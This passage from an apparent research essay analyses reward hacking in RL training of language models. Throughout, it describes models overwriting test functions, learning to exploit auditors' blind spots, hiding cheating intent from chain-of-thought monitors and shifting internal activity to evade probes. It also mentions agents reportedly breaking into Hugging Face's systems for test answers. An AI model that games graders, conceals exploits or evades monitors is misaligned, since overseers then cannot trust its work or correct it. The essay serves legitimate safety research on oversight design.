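The first catch now comes around step 28 instead of step 87, but only because exploits are already seven times as common. Whether one catch can offset 19 rewarded exploits depends on how advantages are computed. Early exploits are often the only rewarded answer in a group of failures. With normalised advantages and 16 answers per group, such an exploit has an advantage of +3.75 if it goes undetected and −3.75 if an audit catches it, however large the penalty. With 5% of episodes audited, the average is +3.4, or 90% of the advantage without audits. With centred advantages, a large enough penalty can offset the rewards, but in LeetCode a caught exploit would have to score below −56.5. A single update would then have to correct for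 many small rewards, and gradient clipping would probably remove much of that correction.

Every method that responds to observed exploits has this weakness. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that looks for new bad habits during training and adds a penalty for each. The system supported longer training and improved answers in clinical counselling and creative writing, but it cannot prevent a habit from appearing.

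### Whether a rare exploit grows

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the training-infrastructure company Prime Intellect, tested how rare a behaviour can be before training and still become dominant. A one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and was rewarded for using a particular word that the prompt never mentioned. The study repeated the experiment with words that the model used more or less often before training.

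| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

Rarity slowed the takeover but did not prevent it. The lowest rates are rough because they correspond to one, two and three stories in 640. A real exploit is also harder to find by chance than a common English word. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, used a more varied setting with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen models there learned to exploit very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects that these models tend not to carry the habit from one problem to another. The LeetCode environment has a single exploit that works on every problem,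 and its prompts name the function to overwrite, so it probably makes discovery easier than most environments do.

Proposition 3.2 of Moya and colleagues gives a condition for growth. Let P be the pass rate, q the share of passes that are exploits, and H/G the ratio of exploits to correct answers. Under their smooth model of training,

d/dt ln(H/G) = P(1 − P)(L + qB).

Here L is the leakage, which is positive when learning the task also favours exploits over correct answers. B is the squared distance between the direction that makes exploits more likely and the direction that makes correct answers more likely. The product qB, which Moya and colleagues call the hack bias, is never negative. It grows with the exploits' share of passes, which creates a feedback loop.

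When exploits are very rare, q is close to zero and the hack bias nearly vanishes, so whether exploits gain on correct answers depends on leakage. In the example with one task and three separately adjustable answers, L is −1 and B is 2, so exploits gain only if they already make up more than half of passes. In LeetCode, the model solved about 20% of problems and exploited 0.09% of the time, so exploits were less than 1% of passes, but they still spread.

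For that to happen in the smooth model, leakage must be positive or B must be very large. Actual training also differs from the smooth model in a way that helps rare exploits. On problems where the model never succeeds honestly, a single exploit is the only pass in its group and receives the largest possible advantage. Parameters shared between problems can then spread the exploit to other problems.

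Moya and colleagues also ran simple bandit problems with different starting shares of exploits. When exploits made up half of passes at the start, the rate of correct answers fell throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 10% it kept rising. Correct answers decline when the shift toward exploits outweighs the growth in passes. Suppose half of all answers pass, 30% of those are exploits, and in one step the pass rate rises by 1 percentage point while the exploit share rises by 2. The higher pass rate adds 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points of correct answers and the shift removes 0.5 × 2 = 1 point, so the rate of correct answers falls by 0.3 points even though the pass rate that a developer sees goes up. Auditing to keep the exploit share low therefore helps more early in training than later, when the hack bias has grown.

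### Forecasting when exploitation begins

If developers knew roughly when an exploit would take off, they could concentrate their audits before that point. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict this onset, defined as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are exploits. They collected 325 training runs on LeetCode problems with 33 training recipes, each a combination of model, problem order, number of answers per problem and learning rate.

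Their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else for each problem, without training a language model. At each step it draws answers from these probabilities, computes their advantages much as GRPO would, and updates the probabilities for all problems, including those not in the batch. It learned how strongly one problem affects another from ten real runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and Deng and colleagues tested it on eight unseen recipes for a four-billion-parameter one. Its typical error in the onset step was 11.3%. Running each recipe five times and taking the typical onset gave an error of 23.5%, because onset varies so much between runs of the same recipe.

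In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the starting rate of exploitation did not determine the onset. Some models that exploited more often before training took longer to reach a 50% exploitation rate. Prime Intellect found a clear relation between starting rate and speed, but it varied only the rewarded word, whereas Deng and colleagues also varied the training recipe. Sampling more answers per problem made the onset earlier, presumably because at least one of them was then more likely to be an exploit.

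Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose among problem orderings. Four orderings chosen this way delayed the onset of exploitation by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones. Accuracy without exploits, measured before the onset, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Training that ends before the delayed onset might avoid widespread exploitation without any penalties.

In another environment, the prompts showed example tests and the grader accepted any answer that passed them. Early on, most of the wrong answers it accepted were ordinary buggy programs, and answers that listed the expected outputs were much rarer, but the latter came to dominate. A developer who audited at random and ranked problems by frequency would have focused on the wrong ones. The simulator instead ranks problems by how strongly an exploit on one raises exploitation on the others. Deng and colleagues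 suggest using this ranking to inspect training problems. It could also direct audits, though they did not test this.

The forecasts require earlier runs on problems from the same pool, in which someone has recognised and labelled the exploit. They help with a known weakness that the developer cannot easily repair, but give no warning of an exploit that nobody has seen.

### Can a later penalty undo an early habit?

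Ajeya Cotra's 2022 *Appendices* on Cold Takes, which accompany an essay on how ordinary training could lead to an AI takeover, give a reason to doubt that late penalties work. Cotra imagines a capable model that finds a security hole and uses it to raise its own reward, perhaps only as an experiment. The reward immediately strengthens whatever inclination led to the act. If people discover the act later and penalise it, the penalty may not be enough to reverse that inclination. Cotra expects the model to learn only to avoid such acts when people could plausibly go back and change the reward.

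Experiments on small models are evidence against the claim that rewarded exploitation is hard to remove. Li and colleagues trained without audits for 80 steps, during which hundreds of exploits probably earned full reward. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes then nearly eliminated exploitation. At low audit budgets, though, exploitation returned after a heavy penalty had seemed to suppress it.

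Other evidence suggests that preventing exploitation works better than removing it later. *Countdown-Code* (2026), the paper that introduced the number-puzzle environment, examined a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned to exploit from examples before reinforcement learning began. Penalties during reinforcement learning held exploitation below 20%. When the researchers instead removed the exploits from the examples and ran the same training, exploitation stayed near zero throughout and the model solved about 78% of puzzles honestly. So a penalty may not fully remove exploitation that starts early, although the two treatments differ in more than timing.

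None of these experiments tests for Cotra's narrower lesson, because after training the researchers looked for the same exploit that the audits had penalised, in the same kind of task. A model that had learned "don't overwrite the tests" and one that had learned "don't do what an auditor would notice" would both pass. Cotra wrote in 2022 that experiments on the models of the time could settle little, because those models lacked the creativity and awareness of their own situation that the argument assumes. Results from models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters are still weak evidence about that argument.

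The partial-audit experiments also leave early discovery almost untested, because every language model in them already exploited the grader often when the audits began. Auditing low-pass groups first would probably work well against rare exploits. An exploit on a problem that the model cannot solve is the only pass in its group, so it goes to the front of the queue and takes one audit to check. An exploit on an easy problem is likely to escape, but it gets a smaller advantage. In a group with 11 passes out of 16, each pass gets an advantage of 0.65, about a sixth of what a lone pass gets. Testing this prediction would require running the audits from the first training step, with a model that does not yet exploit the grader.

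### When the model cannot do the task

If a problem is too hard for the model and all 16 answers fail, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If one answer is an exploit and an audit penalises it, each of the 15 failures becomes slightly more likely, but an almost correct program is reinforced no more than a hopeless one. The penalty discourages the only behaviour that would have earned a reward, without steering the model toward a solution.

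This helps explain why removing exploits did not make the LeetCode model of Li and colleagues detectably better at solving problems. It also means the incentive to exploit remains as strong as ever. Only the penalty counteracts it, so nothing will if the audits lapse or miss an exploit the model finds.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed this competition in two models with three to four billion parameters, which could rewrite the tests for LeetCode problems. In the first ten steps, the models rewrote the tests in many of their answers, but their own programs failed the new checks. They then made mostly honest attempts until about step 25, but these seldom succeeded on medium and hard problems. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that cannot fail, and exploitation dominated the rest of training. The pattern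 appeared in all five runs of each model.

Wu and Tang tested whether scarce honest reward caused exploitation to return by limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each update. The lower they set the limit, from 50 down to 10, the sooner exploitation came back. In their first phase, the early attempts to rewrite the tests failed, so an audit of only passing episodes would have missed this early sign of the later exploitation. Reading a few failed episodes early in training could reveal an exploit before it earns any reward.

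Models can respond similarly to hopeless tasks outside training. *The Troy Moment* (2026) identifies persistence as a precursor of exploitation, since a model that keeps optimising after it runs out of legitimate approaches can end up searching for a loophole. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories to find a direction in three models' internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, activity along this direction rose over the turns leading up to an exploit. Reducing it moderately made a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model cheat less, but reducing it further made the model treat failing tests as passing. In GPT-OSS-20B, this activity did not distinguish exploits from honest failures, so it could not serve as an alarm for all models.

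False alarms do the most damage where honest success is rare. Auditors may well misjudge the first honest solution to a hard problem, since it often looks unlike the solutions they expect, and the model may not produce another for a long time. Suppose an audit catches 80% of exploits but wrongly flags 20% of unusual honest solutions. The table gives the average advantage of the only pass in a group of 16. It assumes that advantages are normalised, and it holds for any penalty below the failure reward.

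| The only pass in the group | No audits | 5% audited | Always audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | +3.75 | +3.45 | −2.25 |
| Unusual honest solution | +3.75 | +3.68 | +2.25 |

At a 5% audit rate, training reinforces a rare exploit and a rare honest solution almost equally. Auditing every lone pass separates the two, but the honest solution loses 40% of its reinforcement. If the auditor judged more than half of unusual honest solutions to be exploits, training would push the model away from them.

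### Easier tasks and demonstrations

One remedy is to make honest solutions succeed often enough to compete with exploits. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* compares training sets of the same size that differ in difficulty. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard set ended in exploitation, compared with six of ten on the easy set. The easy-set runs that did exploit started about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easy-set runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented exploitation in some runs rather than just delaying it. In Wu and Tang's experiments, easier problems prevented exploitation in one model, but the other model, which solved fewer of them, still returned to it.

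The order of the problems can cancel this benefit. Deng and colleagues found that training on easy problems before hard ones led to earlier exploitation than many other orderings. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when correct answers are scarce and compete little with an exploit the model has already discovered. Mixing easy problems in throughout training looks safer than putting them first.

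Prime Intellect adds that a hidden reward can also take over sooner when a task is too easy. Its model had to follow several writing instructions while a hidden reward favoured the word "silver". The word took over after 38 steps if the instructions were practically impossible to satisfy together, after 47 if they were trivial, and after 77 if they were moderately hard. The result for trivial tasks does not carry over directly to exploits of a pass-or-fail grader, because the hidden word earned something on top of the ordinary reward. An exploit of a pass-or-fail grader earns the same reward as an honest pass, so a model that always solves a problem gains nothing by exploiting the grader.

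Demonstrations, which are example answers that the model imitates before reinforcement learning, can supply the first honest successes on tasks where the model would otherwise have none. They can also teach exploits. In *Countdown-Code*, the model picked up its habit of exploiting the grader from exploits among the examples, and removing them required a reliable check of every example. This check is expensive, but the developer does it only once, on a fixed set, while audits continue throughout training. A limited budget for careful evaluation may therefore be better spent on the demonstrations than on the early episodes.

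### Rewarding reports that a task is impossible

Neither remedy helps if the task has no honest solution, for example because a file is missing or two tests contradict each other. An exploit is then the only way to pass. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* mentions a 2026 incident in which agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents' tasks reportedly lacked necessary files.

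A developer can instead let the model report that a task is impossible and reward the report if it is right. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure 0 and a correct report 0.5. On an impossible task, the honest alternative to exploiting then earns 0.5 rather than 0. If audits cover 5% of episodes and recognise 80% of exploits, the reward gap between a pass and a caught exploit has to exceed 12.5 for honesty to earn more on average, compared with 25 without the report option.

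The reward also encourages the model to give up. If the checker wrongly accepts 10% of false reports, a false report earns 0.05 on average, so the model earns more by filing one than by attempting any task it solves less than 5% of the time. Those are the tasks it has the most to learn from. A higher reward for reports would lower the necessary penalty but raise this threshold, so the checker has to be accurate.

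The model can make its reports easier to check by attaching evidence that someone can verify quickly, such as a directory listing without the missing file, or by asking the one question that would resolve an ambiguity. It can also state how likely it thinks the report is to succeed, and the developer can score that estimate with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If a report has a 30% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 30% and 0.57 for stating 90%. To discourage silence, the developer can plant tasks known to be impossible and penalise a model that fails to report them. A model might learn to recognise the planted tasks, so some random checks of ordinary episodes remain necessary.

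Planted tasks can also be made impossible to pass honestly. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding benchmarks, does this by changing one expected value in the tests or adding a check that contradicts another. Passing the changed tests is then proof of an exploit, as *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) explains. Mixed into training, such tasks would work as audits with perfect detection and no false alarms, and would need only the cheap grader. But they are easy to get wrong. In one benchmark, the change broke the test file in 54 of 348 tasks of the first kind and 66 of 348 of the second, and these tasks had to be discarded.

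Cotra expects planted temptations like these to make a model more cautious, including in some cases where it could have got away with an exploit. But planted tasks deter only the kinds of exploit that developers can imagine, and a model that knows things they don't may recognise an opportunity they could not have staged.

Developers can also instruct a model to report impossible tasks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses a written code of conduct that tells the model to state the conflict, implement the specification faithfully and not search for a trick. Such an instruction is easy to add, but if only passes earn reward, training will discourage the model from following it. Instructions can also backfire. When Prime Intellect told its one-billion-parameter model not to write about metals, the model learned to exploit the hidden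 reward for "silver" after 41 steps instead of 64, perhaps because the instruction introduced the topic.

### Auditing more at the start

The timing example also suggests auditing heavily early in training. Before training, about one pass in 220 was an exploit, so a developer needs about 220 audits to find the first one, whatever the audit rate. If the developer audits 5% of passes, this takes 87 steps, and 19 exploits go unpunished before the first catch. If the developer audits every pass, about 51 per step, it takes a little over four steps, and no exploits go unpunished before the first catch.

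After the first catch, full auditing becomes expensive, but if the developer returns to a 5% audit rate, a rare exploit can grow again. A compromise is to keep a high audit rate for newly successful behaviour, such as the first passes on a problem the model had never solved or a lone pass among failures, and to audit a small random share of all other passes. No published experiment has tried this from the start of training.

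The penalty has to fall as the audit rate rises. A gap of 25 suits 5% audits with 80% detection. If the system audits every new success and keeps that gap, an unusual honest solution with a 20% chance of a false alarm gets an average reward of 1 − 0.2 × 25 = −4, far below the reward for failing. A gap of 1.25 gives exploits the same average reward as before and raises the honest solution's average to 0.75. The smaller gap also avoids extreme penalties in the period when the model's few successes matter most.

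Catching an exploit early also gives the developer time to repair the grader. Once an audit finds an empty run_tests, the developer can load the real tests after the model's code, so that they replace any function with the same name. The exploit then stops earning reward in every later episode, audited or not. In the unaudited run, the same repair at step 80 would have come after nearly 900 rewarded exploits, and it would not have removed any general habit of looking for such gaps that the model had learned from them.

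## Does punishing caught exploits teach the task or teach concealment?

An audit that changes rewards becomes part of the grader, so the model trains against the ordinary grader and the audits together. This combination is stricter, but an exploit that the auditor doesn't recognise still earns the full reward. Training may therefore teach the model to avoid only the exploits that audits catch. The audit results alone would still look like success, because audits would find fewer and fewer exploits whether the model had learned the task or switched to exploits they miss.

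The proof by Moya and colleagues that training records cannot reveal exploits applies to the combined grader too. They assumed that an audit always returns the right answer. Suppose instead that the cheap grader and the auditor both accept program B. The record, including every audit verdict, is then the same whether B is correct or an exploit, so more audits by the same auditor cannot distinguish the two cases. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor with blind spots would push a model toward those blind spots.

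### Why penalties might favour concealment

Training penalises an exploit only when the auditor catches it. If the auditor misses some exploits, the model earns the most reward by following the rules except where breaking them will go unnoticed.

Suppose the model cannot solve any of 100 tasks honestly but can exploit the grader on all of them. The auditor always recognises the exploit on 90 of the tasks and never on the other 10. A pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the system audits 5% of passes at random. The table shows the average reward per task for three habits.

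| Habit | Penalty gap of 25 | Penalty gap of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit on every task | −0.125 | −1.25 |
| Never exploit | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit only where the auditor is blind | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Doubling the penalty makes indiscriminate exploitation much less rewarding, but it doesn't affect a model that uses only exploits the auditor would miss. Random selection doesn't deter that model either, because it hides which episodes the system will audit but not which exploits the auditor would recognise.

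Reinforcement learning often produces rules with exceptions when the exceptions earn more reward. A system that learns to play Pac-Man avoids the ghosts except when they turn blue, because then it can eat them for points. Simplicity can therefore favour "don't exploit" over the same rule with an exception only if the two earn about the same reward.

"Don't exploit" and "don't get caught" earn the same reward if the model never finds an exploit that the auditor misses, because they then call for the same behaviour on every training task. The objection is much weaker in this case, because it shows only that training permits the wrong lesson. The incentive to learn that lesson grows with the share of tasks on which the model finds an exploit the auditor misses. In the example that share is 10%, so concealment earns 0.10 more per task than honesty. At 0.1% it would earn 0.001 more, which ordinary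 noise in the updates could easily hide.

Planted opportunities to exploit the grader don't clearly solve the problem. Prisoners who are caught and punished after several escape attempts may stop trying, but they will probably still leave if the guards disappear and the gate is open, because the punishments taught them which attempts fail. Similarly, a model penalised in training for taking planted opportunities may only get better at recognising them.

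The analogy is imperfect because training changes the parameters that produced the exploit, whereas punishment mainly gives a prisoner information. The LeetCode runs of Li and colleagues provide some evidence that this difference matters. Answers that solved the problem but also defined run_tests nearly disappeared, although the audits never penalised them. A model that had learned only to avoid penalties would have had no reason to stop writing such answers. The penalty therefore discouraged defining run_tests even in answers that were never penalised, at least for this one trick in a small model with an accurate auditor.

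### When a small chance of detection deters

An optimistic view of oversight holds that developers don't need to catch every deception, because even a small chance of detection can make deception a losing strategy if the penalty is large enough. The break-even formula supports this for exploits whose detection rate the developer knows. In general, the view depends on three further conditions.

First, the supervisor must be able to distinguish exploits that are easy to catch from those that are hard to catch, because the break-even condition has to hold for each kind separately. With a = 1, b = 0, 5% of passes audited and a gap of 25, any exploit that an audit recognises less than 80% of the time is still profitable on tasks the model can't solve honestly. A gap of 400 lowers that threshold to 5%, but no finite gap lowers it to zero, so exploits that audits recognise rarely enough will remain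 profitable.

The second condition is a low false-alarm rate, because false alarms limit how far the developer can raise the gap. If the auditor condemns 2% of honest passes, the gap can be at most 1,000, and the threshold at that gap is also 2%. So if the auditor condemns an exploit no more often than honest work, no penalty can deter the exploit without also making honest success worthless.

A developer could do better by setting heavier penalties for kinds of exploit that are harder to catch. An honest answer would then risk the heaviest penalty only if the auditor mistook it for a hard-to-catch exploit. But the developer would need to know how often the auditor recognises each kind of exploit, including kinds that have never appeared in an audit.

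The third condition concerns how the penalty affects the model. In training, the optimiser updates the parameters in response to the penalty whether or not the model cares about reward. But if a capable model chooses actions by reasoning about their consequences, the prospect of a penalty deters it only if reward matters to its goals. Penalising the exploits that audits catch would still make them less likely, but the model might exploit the grader for some other reason when it has a new opportunity.

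### Whether an audit has to be perfect

Defenders of audits reply that an auditor only has to be good enough that the model can't exploit it systematically, which is a much lower standard than catching every exploit. A miss helps the model only if it can produce similar misses again. If the auditor misses 20% of exploits at random, the model can't learn to repeat the misses, and a slightly larger penalty makes up for them.

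*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda, offers some support for this reply. They simulated monitors by flipping the true labels at random for a fixed share of answers. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors that were at least as accurate before training.

Their 90% case, in which the monitor caught 90% of exploits, shows why. Their coding environment gave a reward of 3.5 for a pass and 0.5 for a failure, and the monitor subtracted 3 from any answer it flagged. An exploit therefore averaged 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. A model that solved 35% of problems honestly averaged about 1.25, even though the monitor wrongly flagged a tenth of its answers. On problems the model could never solve, an honest attempt averaged only 0.2, so exploiting still gave a higher reward.

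A model can learn to exploit a detector's mistakes, but training against a detector can still produce a mostly honest model if the detector is accurate enough. The 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment by the AI safety organisation FAR, in which human labellers preferred deceptive answers unless a lie detector exposed them. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, models trained by reinforcement learning learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. Strongly limiting how far the model could move from an honest starting point also kept it mostly honest.

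Using several different checks may also help. The essay describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to hide flaws in code from monitors. The model learned to use its reasoning to evade a monitor that saw only the finished code, and to evade one that also saw the reasoning. When it trained against both at once, its reasoning no longer helped it succeed without alerting the monitor that saw the reasoning.

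These results support the defenders on behaviour during training, but they don't resolve the prisoner's problem. A model that finds no rewarding exploit during audited training may still exploit a grader later, when no one is checking. To test for this, a developer would have to look for exploits in new settings, using a check that played no part in training. The detectors in these experiments also examined every answer. The 80% figure may not apply to an auditor that examines 5% of answers, since 95% of exploits would earn the full reward however accurate the auditor was.

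### What happens when models train against monitors

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a coding model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without revealing its intent there (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). The monitor saw the reasoning but not the model's actions. Josh Levy argues, in a comment summarised in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, that this made concealment the easy option, because the model had to change only what it wrote about the cheating.

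The essay also describes a framework from Kaufmann and colleagues, which predicts that pressure on a model's reasoning will make that reasoning less informative when the reward for it conflicts with the reward for the result. Random audits can create such a conflict. If the low-fidelity grader still rewards exploits and the auditor penalises models that admit to them in their reasoning, a model earns more reward on average by leaving out the admission. An auditor whose verdicts affect the reward is therefore safer if it judges only the work and leaves the reasoning to checks that don't affect training.

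Wong and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of ways to train against monitors. They trained Qwen3-4B in the LeetCode environment and two others, with ten runs per setting. One kind of monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The other was a larger language model that judged only Qwen3-4B's answers, since it wrote no separate reasoning. Both kinds examined every answer, unlike a random audit.

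In the coding environment, most runs with the standard penalty still ended in exploitation, whichever monitor was used. The model trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, but far fewer than a model trained without the loophole. The model trained against the probe solved slightly fewer than before training.

Part of this failure came from weak penalties rather than concealment. The standard penalty only lowered a caught exploit's reward to that of an honest failure, so exploiting still raised the expected reward on hard problems at any detection rate below 100%. With a penalty half as large, even a caught exploit received a reward of 2. Wong and colleagues report that under light, infrequent penalties the model learned to exploit the grader without first evading the monitor.

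Doubling the penalty gave the reflected penalty, under which exploiting earns less than an honest failure only if the monitor catches more than half of exploits. In tests on exploits from other runs, the probe caught 51% and the judge 67%, so even this penalty would be too small if the probe's catch rate fell slightly. Heavier penalties and more sensitive monitors suppressed exploitation more often.

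The monitors also became less accurate during training, which a weak penalty alone would not explain. In the first three runs against the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges that had no influence on those runs lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same answers. Wong and colleagues caution that all these judges may have been too weak or poorly instructed. But the result shows that keeping a judge out of training doesn't keep it accurate if it shares the training judge's weaknesses.

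In the other two environments, improved monitors did much better. The medical chat environment gives half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The biography environment rewards detail so generously that the model learns to invent facts. Wong and colleagues made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard tasks with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and discarded the answers that the probe flagged instead of penalising them. The table shows the percentage-point change in the exploit rate compared with unmonitored training.

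| Environment | Monitor | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In medical chat, both improved monitors reduced exploitation to the level seen in training without the loophole. The biography results depended heavily on the judge, and discarding answers in that setting made the probe slightly less effective. Training against a monitor therefore doesn't always lead to concealment, but Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented exploitation without some loss of performance.

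### Concealment without exploits

Training can weaken a detector even if the model never exploits the grader. In one coding run, Wong and colleagues set the probe to be very sensitive, and it flagged about 60% of answers at first, all false alarms because the answers contained no exploits. By the end of the run it flagged almost nothing. When they then tested it on exploits from other runs, it caught 48% of them, down from 89% before training.

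The false alarms alone had rewarded the model for changing whatever the probe responded to. A developer who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the run was a success. False alarms in audits can therefore do more than discourage honest work. If an auditor often marks honest answers as exploits because of some superficial feature, the model will drop that feature, and the auditor may lose a clue that also helped it recognise real exploits.

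*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), another FAR study, found two kinds of concealment when models were trained against deception detectors in a coding environment. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, either the models' internal activity shifted until the detectors stopped responding, or the models justified the exploits in their answers. Training produced honest models instead when it strongly limited how far the model could move from its starting point and the penalty was large enough.

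One interpretation of such results is that the model may come to treat an exploit as acceptable after being rewarded for it repeatedly, rather than learning to hide it. A detector trained to recognise deception has less to detect if the model no longer represents its behaviour as deceptive. Removing the detector from the reward would not prevent this change, because the rewarded practice causes it.

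This matters for random audits, since at a 5% audit rate the model practises at least 19 of every 20 exploits with full reward. Even if the penalties eventually suppress the exploits, that practice may already have changed how the model judges them. Practice can't explain the result in the run without exploits, though, because the model had none to practise. There may therefore be two processes, one driven by the detector's penalties and the other by rewarded exploits. Auditing heavily early in training would reduce the second.

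### Penalising or discarding

Instead of penalising a caught exploit, a developer can discard the answer so that it has no effect on the update, or leave the reward unchanged and use the finding only to measure exploitation and repair the grader.

In this example, a group of 16 LeetCode answers contains eight exploits, two correct answers and six failures. The table shows the group-normalised advantages if the system audits every pass and the auditor makes no mistakes.

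| Treatment of exploits | Each exploit | Each correct answer | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | +0.75 | +0.75 | −1.25 |
| Scored as failures | −0.37 | +2.56 | −0.37 |
| Discarded | 0 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| Reflected penalty | −0.87 | +1.91 | +0.52 |

Discarding the exploits leaves a group of eight, in which training makes the correct answers more likely and the failures less likely, as usual. The reflected penalty makes the failures more likely, so discarding interferes less with learning the task. Discarding also does less harm when the auditor makes a mistake. If the only honest pass in a group of failures triggers a false alarm, the reflected penalty gives it an advantage of −3.75, while discarding it gives 0.

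However, discarding an exploit doesn't teach the model that it was wrong. Wong and colleagues discarded every exploit using perfect labels, and exploitation still took over in four of ten runs. The labels did not count an answer as an exploit if it defined its own run_tests and also solved the problem, or if its attempt to replace the tests failed. Those answers stayed in training and sustained the habit.

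The group in the table shows how this can happen. Suppose the two correct answers also define run_tests, so that ten of the 16 answers share the habit. The total push toward the habit is the sum of their advantages, which is +7.5 without audits, +3.2 if the system discards the exploits, +2.2 if it scores them as failures and −3.1 with the reflected penalty. Only the reflected penalty pushes against the habit, because the eight penalised exploits then outweigh the two rewarded answers.

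Discarding caught exploits puts less pressure on the model to evade the detector than punishing them does. When Wong and colleagues discarded the answers that their probe flagged, the model's internal activity no longer shifted away from the probe. Exploits that the probe had missed from the start still spread, though, and discarding brought no benefit when the monitor was a judge. An undetected exploit still earns more than a discarded one, so the model keeps some incentive for concealment.

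Heavy penalties carry the opposite risk, that the monitor will dominate the reward. Wong and colleagues compared the average size of the monitor's penalties with the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. When the penalties were relatively large, fewer runs ended in exploitation, but the model's internal activity shifted further away from the probe. With the heaviest penalty, applied in proportion to the monitor's score, the model stopped solving problems in 40% of runs and wrote useless answers that drew little or no penalty. Across all settings, this happened in only 12 of 670 runs.

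Discarding caught exploits has a more basic weakness when audits are random. At a 5% audit rate with 80% detection, the system discards 4% of exploits, and the other 96% keep their reward. A developer can make up for rare audits with a larger penalty, but can't discard an answer more than once. Discarding therefore suits a cheap monitor that reads every answer. Audits can help by finding new exploits for the monitor to look for.

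### Auditing only to measure and repair

If audit results never affect the reward, training doesn't directly reward the model for evading the auditor, so the audits continue to measure how common exploits are. If audits of 300 randomly chosen passes find nothing, a developer can be about 95% confident that exploits the auditor can recognise make up less than 1% of passes. If the audits had been shaping the reward for thousands of steps, the same result would be much weaker evidence that exploits are rare, because the model might have shifted to exploits that the auditor can't recognise.

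*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* illustrates the difference with an example from Matt MacDermott. Suppose 90% of the training methods that a developer might try produce misaligned models. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a model can easily be trained to pass it. If the developer trains against the test, every model passes and the chance that a given model is aligned stays at 10%. If the developer instead trains without the test and rejects the models that fail it, 9% of all models are aligned and pass, and 9% are misaligned and pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

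The example shows how useful a test can be when it is kept out of training, but not how often training defeats a test, because it assumes that training can do so easily. The drawback is that only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six attempts on average to get one that does. A second, equally accurate test with independent errors would raise the chance that a passing model is aligned from 50% to 90%. Repeating the first test may add little, because a misaligned model that passed once may pass again for the same reason.

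Even this use applies some selection pressure. A developer who changes the training method after each failed test slowly selects for models that pass, including misaligned ones. The pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, where the reward guides every update, but it grows with the number of attempts.

If audits are used only for measurement, exploits keep their reward until someone acts on the findings. Repairing the grader removes the conflict between grader and auditor that leads training to reward concealment. But repairs take time and work only for exploits that someone has found and knows how to block. A repair also cannot undo what the model has already learned, so the developer may have to return to an earlier version of the model.

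The essay suggests another response, in which a language model describes the misbehaviour in general terms and the developer turns the description into principles for further training. This may teach the model something broader than avoiding one detected trick, but the essay reports no test of it.

Developers can also keep some audit results out of training. Suppose the system audits 5% of passes and sends a fifth of the results only to the developers. Audits that can lead to a penalty then cover 4% of passes, and with 80% detection the break-even gap on tasks the model can't solve honestly rises from 25 to about 31. In exchange, the developers can compare the withheld results with those used in training.

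The comparison is informative only if the held-out audits use a different method. If the same auditor did both, both sets of results would miss the exploits it can't detect. Suppose the auditor used in training reports that exploits have fallen from 10% of passes to 1%, while a human expert checking a separate random sample finds 8%. Most of the apparent improvement then comes from concealment, or from exploits that the first auditor never recognised.

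How often the developer updates a detector used in training also matters. The essay cites Neel Nanda's view that training against a fixed probe is less dangerous than training against one that researchers refit about every hundred steps. After training against a fixed probe, a new one would probably still work. Constant refitting would probably suppress exploits better, but it could also teach the model not to represent them in any form that probes can read, so no similar tool would work for the final check. A developer who keeps improving the auditor during training faces the same trade-off, and has more reason to keep a different kind of check in reserve.

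## Can audits stay accurate as models grow stronger?

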